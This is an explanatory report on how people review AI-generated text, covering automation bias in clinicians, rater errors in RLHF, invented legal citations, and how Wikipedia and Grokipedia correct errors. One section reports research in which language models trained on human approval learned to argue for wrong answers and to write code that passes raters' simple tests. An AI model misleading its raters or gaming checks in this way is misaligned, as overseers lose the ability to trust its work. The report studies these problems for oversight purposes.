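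At three minutes per claim, the job takes 50 hours, or about 3.6 hours for each error caught. Three minutes may be optimistic, because the people who labelled facts for Semnani and colleagues took 6.5 minutes per fact, even with the evidence already collected. At that pace, the job would take 108 hours.

The review improves the text, since only 0.6% of the 937 claims that the reviewer passes are false, compared with 2% of all claims before the review. But 49 of the 63 claims that the reviewer flags are true, so someone has to check each flagged claim. An editor who simply rewrote all 63 would remove at most 14 errors and could introduce 49.

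The figures get worse as errors become rarer, even if the reviewer is just as good:

| False claims per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Hours per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 45 | 61% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 49 | 22% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 50 | 3% | 36 |

If a reviewer catches 70% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, false alarms outnumber real catches when fewer than 6.7% of the claims are false. A more accurate AI system is therefore harder to review, because each remaining error takes more work to find and a larger share of the reviewer's objections are mistaken.

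When errors are rare, reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of a reviewer's flags more than catching more errors does. With 2 false claims per 1,000, a reviewer who caught both but still wrongly flagged 5% of true claims would be right in only 4% of flags. One who still caught 70% of false claims but wrongly flagged only 0.5% of true ones would be right in 22%.

A second reviewer can reduce false alarms. If two reviewers with the original rates independently check the set of claims containing 20 errors, and an editor acts only on claims that both flag, false alarms fall from 49 to about 2. The number of errors caught also falls, from 14 to about 10, and the cost doubles. False alarms fall less if both reviewers distrust the same true claims.

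### Deferring to the machine

This arithmetic leaves out the influence an AI answer can have on reviewers, who usually see it before forming their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, long before chatbots. A later section covers the problem it poses for laws that require human oversight of AI.

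A randomised trial from the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors catch errors in a language model's recommendations. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and the usual reference works. One group got the recommendations unaltered, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

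Other doctors scored the quality of the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. Participants were free to ignore the advice, but around 70% used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

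Experience gives reviewers some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. Even very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half correctly (45.5%) when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

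The effect looks much smaller in a study of pathologists, but its figures aren't comparable with the radiologists' because they include assessments in which the AI advice was right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across an important 25% threshold to agree with the advice. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

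### Wording and citations that win approval

The way an answer is written also affects how many of its errors people find. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed several language models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Online workers then marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error more carefully themselves. The workers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive text than in cautious text.

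In the same study, other workers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered this score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. More assertive texts tended to score higher (correlation 0.68). The models date from 2023, but the results reflect the raters as much as the models.

Raters' errors matter because developers use their ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score highly on the second. If raters approve of confident mistakes, training can produce more of them.

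*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well human raters caught errors by two small models. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. After the researchers trained it with a scorer based on the general public's votes, raters approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but its accuracy barely changed. Raters accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7% before the training. With a different scorer, the raters' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

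The trained model learned to pick out or invent evidence for wrong answers and to argue for them consistently. The other model, which wrote programs, learned to produce incorrect code that passed the simple tests raters tend to run. The researchers had partly built in this second result by rewarding the model for passing each program's two simplest tests, because raters in a trial run had mostly used simple tests. The experiment shows that training on approval can have this effect, but it used two small models, so it can't show how strong the effect is in current products.

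Citations can also lead reviewers to approve an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, along with passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. The doctors judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

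CORA helped on average, raising the share of correct answers from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 changes from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. However, when CORA was wrong, doctors who had been right usually kept their answer only if they thought that none of the passages supported CORA (23 of 25 cases). If they thought that at least one did, they kept it in 8 of 23 cases.

So even doctors who opened the sources often judged them wrongly. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like support without containing the evidence needed to answer the question. But 48 decisions are very few, and nobody assigned the citations at random. The doctors also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because they already believed the answer.

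### What raters earn and how long they get

Several of these experiments depended on people hired through online marketplaces, and the researchers published the terms.

| | Workers | Task | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | US residents with no required expertise | Check ten figures against tables | No limit; about 55 seconds per table | £1.95 for all ten |
| Wen and colleagues, questions | 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students | Judge an answer about a long passage | 3 minutes | $3 if right, $1.50 if wrong |
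| Wen and colleagues, programs | 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering | Judge a program | 10 minutes | $1 to $9, depending on accuracy and confidence |

Beck's workers spent about nine minutes on the tables, so they earned less than £13 an hour once the time spent reading instructions is included. The passages in Wen's experiment had about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or several thousand words, which most people would take around a quarter of an hour to read. Raters had three minutes, so they could only search for the relevant part or trust the model's quotations, and a quotation chosen to mislead is most likely to fool someone who hasn't read the rest.

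Paying for accuracy didn't help in Beck's experiment. Half of the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and they did no better than the others. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely. Or the workers may have already been trying hard but not known the rules well enough, in which case no bonus would have helped with the errors that only 31% of them caught.

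The design of the form did affect which mistakes workers made. Some workers only had to say that a figure was wrong, while others also had to type in the correct one. Those who had to type accepted more wrong figures but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was about the same. An organisation that wants to catch as many errors as possible should probably let reviewers flag a claim without correcting it.

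The workers' attitudes to AI predicted their results better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptical workers caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Companies that hire raters seldom measure these attitudes.

Companies often judge a group of raters by how much they agree with one another. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when the raters have all seen the same AI suggestion.

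### Court filings that cite invented cases

Unlike most reviewers, lawyers have a reference to check against, because courts publish their decisions and anyone can look up whether a cited case exists. Many people who used AI to write court documents didn't look up the cases they cited.

In 2023, a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the case and some free tools for checking citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), published on 23 November, reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, has since collected 2,334 cases worldwide that involve AI-invented material. Charlotin's list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, leaves out mere accusations and generally includes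 a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material.

Not all of these are failures by professionals. LawDistrict, an online provider of legal forms, found that people representing themselves were responsible for 60% of the American cases, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. Many of them can't afford a lawyer and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

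Some judges have issued orders containing fabricated material. In October 2026, a federal appeals court removed a judge from a lawsuit about teaching in Mississippi's public schools. His temporary order had cited a decision that doesn't exist, quoted invented legislation and relied on statements by fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that he blamed a law clerk's use of AI and called the errors clerical. A state judge in Oklahoma has also admitted that he used ChatGPT for research and then cited two nonexistent cases in an order.

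In LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors in American filings, 53% were invented cases, which a search for the name or number would have exposed. Another 20% were false quotations, which take a search through the text of the decision to catch. The remaining quarter or so described a real case wrongly, and someone has to read and understand the decision to catch those errors.

The number of cases has been falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, and thinks the total is small, all things considered. Lawyers still use AI. In a Law360 survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer trainees said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But the count includes only errors that a court noticed. If models now invent fewer cases and misdescribe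 more real ones, the count could be falling partly because the errors are harder to notice.

Besides their records, courts have the advantage of opposing lawyers, who gain if they find a mistake and whose client pays them to look for one. An encyclopedia article about a rowing club has no opposing side to check it in this way.

### Warnings from other AI models

Software could help reviewers find errors they would otherwise miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. It found more bugs than contractors paid to review the same kind of code, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems.

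A newer randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings on 72 doctors with AI training. As in the earlier trial, they diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, this time version 5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw two cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and the other was a traffic light with a score for each recommendation. The researchers calculated this score by averaging ratings from three language models of different families. Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

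That gain is useful and about half the size of the loss that flawed advice caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and cases. The doctors saw both cues together, so the result doesn't show how much the traffic light helped by itself.

The planted errors may also have made the warnings look better than they would be in practice. Other models probably wouldn't make an error that a researcher wrote into ChatGPT's advice, so they can recognise it. But they often share ChatGPT's own errors, so the light could be green for a wrong answer, which might do more harm than having no light at all.

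Half of the recommendations in this trial were wrong, which also kept false alarms low relative to real warnings. When errors are rarer, a software critic can add many more false alarms than catches. Suppose that a critic raises a reviewer's detection rate from 70% to 85% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 10%. With 20 errors in 1,000 claims, the reviewer now catches 17 instead of 14 but wrongly flags 98 true claims instead of 49. False alarms also annoyed the Wikipedia editors who tried CLAIRE.

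### When the reviewer knows less than the system

So far the reviewer has known the subject at least as well as the AI system, or could have looked it up, but in some fields that is no longer true. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists, who also supplied the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, solved 49 of them.

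Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several of its correct answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found that the mistakes were in the specialists' own solutions.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same on a larger scale. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere re-examined six widely used collections of test questions. In the three based on published exercises and exams, they checked 152 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had supposedly failed on every attempt. The model had made a mistake on only four. In the other 148, the question was faulty, the official answer was wrong, or the grading software had rejected a correct answer. For one problem about a rope around three balls, the software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key listed the same quantity as √6P/18.

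For those three collections, the physicists reviewed only the answers that the graders had marked wrong, so any wrong answer that matched a wrong key still counted as correct. Checks like these can raise a model's score but never lower it, so the corrected figures may be slightly too high.

When a reviewer disagrees with a system, the sensible response is to do the work again, as Chandra's specialists did. If a system is wrong on 2% of questions and an expert on 6%, and they are never wrong on the same question, they disagree on about 8% of questions. The system is right in three out of four of those disagreements. An expert who always overruled it would therefore make the results worse, while one who always deferred to it would catch none of its errors. Redoing the work is feasible for a calculation, which anyone with the skill can repeat.

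In mathematics, software can check a proof even if no available person understands it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

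A proof checker such as Lean reads a proof in a formal language and accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms or results it has already checked. The outcome doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, but that is much less work than checking hundreds of steps.

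Nobody can build the same thing for factual prose, because facts about the world don't follow from definitions. Whether the rowing club began in 1887 or 1894 depends on what some people did. The words are also less precise. "Founded" could refer to the first outing, the first meeting or the day the club adopted its rules, and an article rarely specifies which.

Software can check the parts of an article that follow from other information. It can confirm that a centenary in 1987 fits a foundation in 1887, that a quotation appears on the cited page, or that a court decision exists. A program could even prove that the club began in 1894, given the premises that the minute book starts with the club's first meeting and that there was never an earlier volume. But somebody who knew the archive would have to supply both premises.

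## How do Wikipedia and Grokipedia correct their errors?

Suppose a local historian has read the rowing club's minute book and wants to correct the founding year of 1887 in an encyclopedia's article on the club. On Wikipedia, she edits the article herself, and other people then decide whether her change stays. On Grokipedia, she submits the correction through a form, and Grok, the language model that wrote the article, accepts or rejects it.

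| | Wikipedia (English edition) | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change | Almost anyone, by editing the article | Anyone with an account, through a form; Grok also makes suggestions |
| Who decides | Other editors, usually after the change has appeared | Grok, before the change appears |
| On what grounds | Published sources, under written rules | Grok's assessment of the request and its sources |
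| What the site records | Every version of the article, who made it, and the discussions | Suggestions and the decisions on them |
| How to appeal | Discussion, then outside opinions, then an open call to all editors | Make a new suggestion |

### Changing the date on Wikipedia

The historian clicks "edit", replaces the year and saves. On most articles, readers see the new version immediately. Administrators, experienced editors with extra powers, lock some disputed articles so that newcomers can only request changes.

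Her change has to satisfy the citation rule, which Wikipedia calls verifiability. Any statement that someone challenges, or is likely to challenge, needs a citation to a reliable published source. The person who adds or restores the statement must supply the citation, so an editor who finds no source for a claim can delete it without proving it false. The rule is stricter for claims about living people, where editors should remove contentious statements at once if they lack a good source.

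Wikipedia's rule concerns whether a published source supports a claim, which makes the historian's correction difficult. A minute book in a public archive counts as published, but so does the date on the boathouse, because Wikipedia also accepts inscriptions in plain sight. She can cite the minute book for what it plainly contains, such as a meeting in 1894. Concluding from this that the club began in 1894 is her own inference, and Wikipedia bans original research. Another editor could restore 1887 with three citations. The two might agree to give both years with their sources, which would at least show readers that the sources disagree.

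Wikipedia stores every version of an article, and anyone can compare two versions to see what changed, when, and from which account. An editor who dislikes a change can revert it, or restore the earlier version, with a click or two, so undoing damage is about as easy as doing it. To keep editors from repeatedly reverting each other, the rules forbid any one person to make more than three reverts to an article within 24 hours. Editors who disagree are supposed to argue on the article's talk page, a public discussion page, instead.

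Nobody has to approve a Wikipedia edit in advance, so the site depends on people finding bad edits afterwards, which editors call patrolling. Some people go through the list of recent changes, and others keep a watchlist of articles they care about. A program called ClueBot NG automatically reverts the most obvious vandalism, often within seconds. A separate group reviews new articles, and Wikipedia asks search engines not to list a new article until one of these reviewers has looked at it or 90 days have passed.

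If the talk page doesn't settle the date, either side can ask an uninvolved editor for a third opinion or take the matter to a noticeboard for disputes. The next step is a request for comment, which invites all editors to join in and usually runs for about a month. An editor who took no part then sums up the result by weighing the arguments against Wikipedia's rules rather than just counting votes, and anyone can ask for a review of that summary. Wikipedia also has an elected Arbitration Committee, but it rules on editors' behaviour, not article content, and nobody else in this process has the authority to declare that the club began in 1894 either.

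### Where Wikipedia's method is weak

Almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year, according to *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). But many of them edit only once or twice, and the English edition alone has more than seven million articles. Each article's information page shows how many people have it on their watchlists, or "fewer than 30" when the number is small. For an article about a rowing club, the number could easily be zero. A false date in such an article can survive for years because no one has looked at it, and surviving that long makes it seem more trustworthy than it is.

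A mistake with a respectable source can remain even in a well-watched article. The wrong launch year for the Casio watch went uncorrected for a decade. Contradictions between articles also persist, as CLAIRE's sample showed.

The citation rule can also work against the person who knows best. In 2012 the novelist Philip Roth published an open letter to Wikipedia in The New Yorker. He had tried to correct a statement about what inspired his novel *The Human Stain*, and an administrator had replied that Wikipedia needed secondary sources, meaning accounts by someone other than Roth. The open letter gave editors a published source to cite, as the television station's piece later did for the watch, but most people can't get a correction published in The New Yorker.

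Wikipedia insists on a published source because its editors usually can't confirm who someone is, and a person who claims to know the truth about a novel, a company or an enemy may be mistaken or lying. Editors can't tell whether that person is right, but they can check whether a published page contains the claim. As a result, errors that have reached print are harder to remove than errors that haven't.

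### Text that takes a minute to write

Checking edits after they appear is practical only if bad edits don't arrive much faster than volunteers can deal with them. Before language models, the effort of writing helped limit their number. A long article with thirty footnotes took hours to write, and the writer had normally opened at least some of the works cited, so reviewers could take a tidy article with plausible references as a sign of care.

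A chatbot can produce the same article in about a minute without anyone opening a source, but checking it takes as long as before. Semnani and colleagues' labellers needed 6.5 minutes per fact, and at that rate an article with 30 facts takes more than three hours to check. A newcomer who posts four such articles in one evening, perhaps in good faith, creates 13 hours of work for other people.

English Wikipedia dealt with the crudest cases first. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete a new article without the usual week of discussion if it is plainly the unreviewed output of a language model. The signs include a sentence addressed to the person who gave the prompt and references to works that don't exist. But an article full of mistakes can still get past this rule if someone deletes that sentence and checks that the links open.

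On 20 March 2026 the English edition went much further. After a request for comment in which roughly 40 editors were in favour and two against, it adopted a policy that prohibits using language models to "generate or rewrite" article content. The stated reason is that such text often violates Wikipedia's core content rules, of which the citation rule is one. The policy has two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and use the ones they have checked, as long as the model adds no content of its own. The policy warns that a model can go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the sentence.
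- Editors may use a model to help translate an article from another language edition, if they follow Wikipedia's guidance on such translations and check the result.

Both exceptions carry risk. 404 Media reported mistakes in AI-assisted translations produced by an organisation whose translators were supposed to check their text against the sources.

Under the policy, stylistic signs alone aren't enough to punish anyone, because some people naturally write like a chatbot. Editors should also consider whether the text follows the core content rules and look at the person's other recent edits. False alarms are as much of a problem here as in the search for rare errors. If 50 of 1,000 new contributions come from a model, and a patroller judging by style flags 80% of those and 5% of the human ones, the patroller will flag 40 machine texts and about 48 written by people.

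Editors can't detect every AI text. They will rarely catch a careful person who generates a paragraph, checks each citation and rewrites the obvious signs of AI writing, though such a paragraph also does the least harm. The ban helps most once editors have established that someone pasted in a chatbot's article, because they can then remove it without spending three hours checking its 30 facts. That returns the work of checking to the person who wanted the text in the encyclopedia.

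The policy has a drawback, because it bans accurate machine-written text along with inaccurate text. It still allows the kind of research help that Adair suggested. It covers only the writing of articles, so an editor can search with a model or run a tool like CLAIRE, then write the sentence and cite the source personally.

Each language edition makes its own rules. Editors of the German edition also voted in early 2026 to ban AI-generated text. Their edition differs in that it has long hidden newcomers' edits from ordinary readers until an experienced editor has looked at them. Fewer bad edits reach the public that way, but volunteers have to spend time on every edit in the queue, including the good ones.

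Wikipedia still banned AI submissions in August, when DiResta and Robertson (2026) compared the two encyclopedias in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. They wrote that Wikipedia refuses such submissions "for better or worse".

### Changing the date on Grokipedia

Grokipedia has no shortage of reviewers' time because Grok reviews the changes that readers suggest. A reader with an account selects a passage, describes the change and can add links to sources. The suggestion joins a public queue with the status "in review". Grok then marks it as approved or rejected, gives a reason, and marks an approved change as "implemented" once it is in the article. Each article has a log of its suggestions. Since version 0.2, released in November 2025, Grok has also made the approved changes itself. Hart, in *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, called the early results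 messy.

In the first few months, the median suggestion to Grokipedia received a decision in about three minutes, according to data from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism cited by DiResta and Robertson. A request for comment on Wikipedia takes about 10,000 times as long. The historian would know the outcome within minutes, and if Grok accepted the minute book as evidence, no other editor could restore 1887.

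Of the requests that DiResta and Robertson collected, 97% were labeled as factual updates, and Grok approved or implemented 76.5% of these before the system stopped in April. These figures suggest that most people were trying to update facts and that Grok usually accepted their requests. However, the label describes the kind of change, so it doesn't prove that the new information was right.

### How a reporter got his entry corrected

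Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, found that Grokipedia's article about him had his biography right but that much of its criticism of him was made up. It described episodes that never happened and cited articles that don't exist. He wrote a blog post about it in January 2026. Savage recounts in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* that a reader using the pseudonym Virginia Belmont then proposed an experiment. She was an experienced Wikipedia editor who had already sent Grokipedia more than 100 suggestions.

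Belmont asked Grok to read the post, confirm that Savage was right and make any corrections needed. Grok rejected the request as too vague, since it proposed no specific change to the text, and too broad for the passage she had selected. It also objected that the only source was a blog by the subject of the article, who might have a motive to counter criticism, and that no independent source supported him.

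Savage considered that reasonable as a general policy, but he had no source to cite for his own correction. Someone who wants to change the date of the attack on Pearl Harbor from 8 December to 7 December can cite many histories. But if a model invents both an event and the magazine article that reported it, the victim has no published record that the magazine never ran the article.

He got round this by looking for a wrong date in the invented material. According to Grokipedia, a National Review writer had accused him on 4 August 2020 of quoting selectively, in an article of 30 July, from a plea agreement. But the agreement, made by the former FBI lawyer Kevin Clinesmith, didn't exist until 19 August. Belmont then tried again, asking only for the removal of that accusation and adding a Justice Department press release about the plea to the blog post.

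Grok agreed to delete the passage. Its stated reason was that, given the date of the plea, a detailed article was unlikely to have appeared earlier. It also described Savage's post as reliable because the post came from the subject of the article and dealt with his own work, a fact that had counted against the post in the first decision.

Savage then suggested further changes himself. He hesitated at first because Wikipedia discourages people from editing articles about themselves, but here Grok was judging his proposals as a kind of third party. Grok rejected some of them, but within days of his first post he had got it to fix or delete most of the false claims. That is faster than many people manage with Wikipedia, and he didn't need a newspaper to write about the errors first.

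On Wikipedia, though, Savage might not have needed the press release. The person who adds a claim has to supply the source, so an editor who looked for the National Review article and couldn't find it could have removed the accusation for that reason alone. Grokipedia instead required the person objecting to the accusation to produce evidence against it. That is a bad rule for a system that invents things, because there is usually no evidence against an invented event. Savage could disprove this one because it happened to include an impossible date.

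In the rowing club's case, the advantage might be reversed. Wikipedia's editors have three published sources for 1887 and a rule that excludes the historian's inference. Grok has no such rule, so a good argument about the boathouse could persuade it, but so could a bad one. Savage's second attempt succeeded with the same blog post, a narrower request and one more link, and anyone can keep rephrasing a request this way. DiResta and Robertson report that the logs contain spam, vandalism and attempts to slant articles politically, as well as genuine corrections.

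### When Grok approves its own suggestions

Both people and Grok suggest edits to Grokipedia. The Tow Center analysed the site's edits from its launch in October 2025 until January 2026. CJR reports that Grok's suggestions rose sharply in December, overtook those from people, and came to make up more than three quarters of the total. Many of Grok's suggestions seem to have come from trending topics or the day's news on X.

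DiResta and Robertson later found a lower share, 57.8%, for Grok's two automated accounts. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because their collection leaned towards popular pages and also covered the summer, when only people were still making suggestions.

Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people, so it evidently didn't approve its own work automatically. For example, it proposed adding to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's article that she had refused an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters, citing his "sexually exploitative rhetoric". It then rejected the suggestion, as many human editors would have, on the grounds that the quarrel was minor and would distract from more notable events.

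However, that decision was about importance, and accuracy is harder for a model to judge in its own work. On 31 January 2026, one day after the release of a batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Elon Musk's article that Musk had never been mentioned in the Epstein files. The new batch mentioned him several times. A second check by the same model could catch such a mistake if a fresh search found the new files, but not if it relied on the same old pages as the first, since those would support the suggestion.

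Acceptance rates don't show how often Grok accepts wrong suggestions. Suppose 90 of 100 suggestions are right and Grok accepts 70. If its decisions don't depend on whether a suggestion is right, it will on average accept 63 right ones and 7 wrong ones, so 10% of the accepted changes will be wrong, the same share as among all the suggestions. If it is good at spotting errors, it might accept 69 right ones and 1 wrong one, so 1.4% will be wrong. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to check a random sample of accepted changes against independent references.

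An approval therefore means different things depending on who made the suggestion, even though a label such as "approved" looks the same either way. If the historian proposes 1894 and Grok approves it, the date has the support of a person who has seen the minute book and a model that draws on the web, and their mistakes are at least partly independent. If Grok proposes 1887 and then approves it, both steps may rely only on the tourist site. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges tend to accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves, and here Grok is judging its own suggestion.

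Most Wikipedia articles have no approval step of this kind. An edit stays until another editor changes or removes it. Its survival is decent evidence that it is correct if hundreds of people watch the page, but close to no evidence if few do, as on a rowing club's page.

### How two researchers discovered that Grokipedia had stopped

In the summer of 2026 Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation at Georgetown University, noticed that some suggestions had been in review for more than six weeks. She wondered at first whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects. To test this, she submitted an uncontroversial fact, that Musk's company SpaceX had sold shares to the public for the first time. Other users had been suggesting the same update since the day after the 12 June sale, and their requests were stuck too.

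She then brought in Ronald Robertson, a research scientist at Stanford who audits search engines. They wanted to examine Grokipedia's most popular pages, on the assumption that if anything was still changing, it would be there. Grokipedia publishes no ranking, so they built a substitute:

1. They took the titles of the 5.9 million pages on the site's own list and found the 10,000 most common words.
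2. They typed each word into the search box, which suggests the most-viewed pages with that word in the title. "The", for instance, brings up The Beatles and Alexander the Great.
3. They combined the suggestions and removed duplicates, which left more than 300,000 pages.
4. They collected the suggestion logs. Of these pages, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, and together they had 225,496.

Grok stopped deciding on suggestions around 24 April. On the page about ChatGPT, it had approved 12 suggestions made that day, and every later one was still in review in August. Decisions had also stopped on big political articles and the page of a second-division football club, so the subject made no difference. Grok's own suggestions had already stopped in stages between March and mid-April. In all, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision.

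That backlog covers only the sampled pages, so the total for the site was probably larger. People were still sending in about 216 suggestions a week, or only about 3,200 between 24 April and the beginning of August. If both figures cover the same pages, about three quarters of the backlog must date from before the stop. Grok may have decided most requests in minutes while leaving thousands of others undecided.

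The logs also showed that more than half of the contributors had made a single suggestion, while 13 people had made nearly 40,000, or 42.6% of all human requests. The most active had submitted over 8,000 corrections to 4,000 pages. Wikipedia also relies on a devoted minority, but its volunteers can keep editing whatever the owners do. One of Grokipedia's frequent contributors complained in June that reviews had been stuck for more than 50 days. He said that someone he took to be on the company's staff had acknowledged the problem but couldn't tell him when it would end.

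Grok might have kept editing articles without recording the changes after the log stopped, so DiResta and Robertson compared the articles themselves, using copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The archive had copies of about 480 pages from both before and after 24 April, and the text of every page was unchanged. If even 1% of such pages had changed, the chance of finding no change among 480 would be less than 1%.

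The stop mattered to people in Savage's position. He got his corrections during the winter. If he had discovered the invented articles in May, his request would have waited in the queue, and chatbots that cite Grokipedia could have kept repeating the old text.

### Accepted edits that turned into rejected ones

The researchers found a second problem when they compared the current logs with those the Tow Center had saved. Many suggestions that Grok had once accepted now appeared as rejected.

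The cause seems to have been a mass rewrite of the encyclopedia on 14 March. Grokipedia ties each suggestion to the passage the user selected. When the rewrite changed the passages, the software could no longer find them, and it relabelled the suggestions as rejected with the message "Highlighted section not found". The Tow Center's copy shows that Grok had approved ten suggestions about the actress Prunella Scales during launch week. Nine now appear as rejected, even though the article seems to contain the changes.

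A volunteer whose correction was made may therefore see a notice that Grok rejected it. Anyone who calculates Grok's acceptance rate from today's log will also get too low a figure, so the 76.5% for factual updates may be an underestimate.

### The restart

Grokipedia began to change again in late September 2026. Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti* reports that Grok started rechecking the sources of existing articles, and that many logs now contained a note to recheck all references. Grok had checked Barack Obama's article two days earlier and Musk's as well, but the last check of the article on Honolulu was about seven months old. Grok accepted The Verge's suggestion to add the release date of a video game. A request for a new article about Meta's Muse chatbot went into review.

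Version 0.3 followed on 30 September, with a new homepage that lists the latest edits and a redesigned live edits page that shows more of them at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026). The articles looked much the same as before. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has not explained the five-month gap. Its head of design had said only that the company hadn't forgotten Grokipedia.

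Grokipedia is accepting corrections again, but one accepted correction to a release date is little evidence of how quickly it now decides requests or what happened to the 13,002 that were waiting. Rechecking references has not eliminated the mistakes either. Adair published his list of 32 errors a month after the restart.

### What outsiders can find out from the records

Anyone can use Wikipedia's records to look up which account added the Casio date, how many people tried to change it, what sources each side offered and who restored it. Editors can therefore show that a newspaper's "confirmation" appeared after the claim did and may have come from it. A 2026 analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which DiResta and Robertson quote, argues that this openness lets people see and contest Wikipedia's bias, whereas Grokipedia moves bias into the behaviour of a model,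 where outsiders can't examine it.

However, public records don't guarantee that anyone will check them. The Casio date was wrong for ten years, even though its complete history was public the whole time. Long arguments also take time to read and can deter newcomers who want to make a simple correction without learning the rules.

Grokipedia's log gives reasons for individual decisions. Savage learned from these reasons what to change in the second request, and that Grok had treated one blog post in two opposite ways. The log also made the stop visible to outsiders. A site that took error reports by email could ignore every report for five months, and no outsider could count them.

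But Grokipedia's log depends on the company that keeps it. The Tow Center had gathered its data from a feed of live edits, which was working on 12 January but returned an error page by 5 March. After that, outsiders had to work out what was happening from page logs, saved copies and complaints on social media. In *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026), the law professor Kate Klonick pointed out that when the log shows no new edits, either the log is broken or editing has stopped, and that it took a great deal of work to find out which. DiResta said she had used so many different checks partly because Musk sues people.

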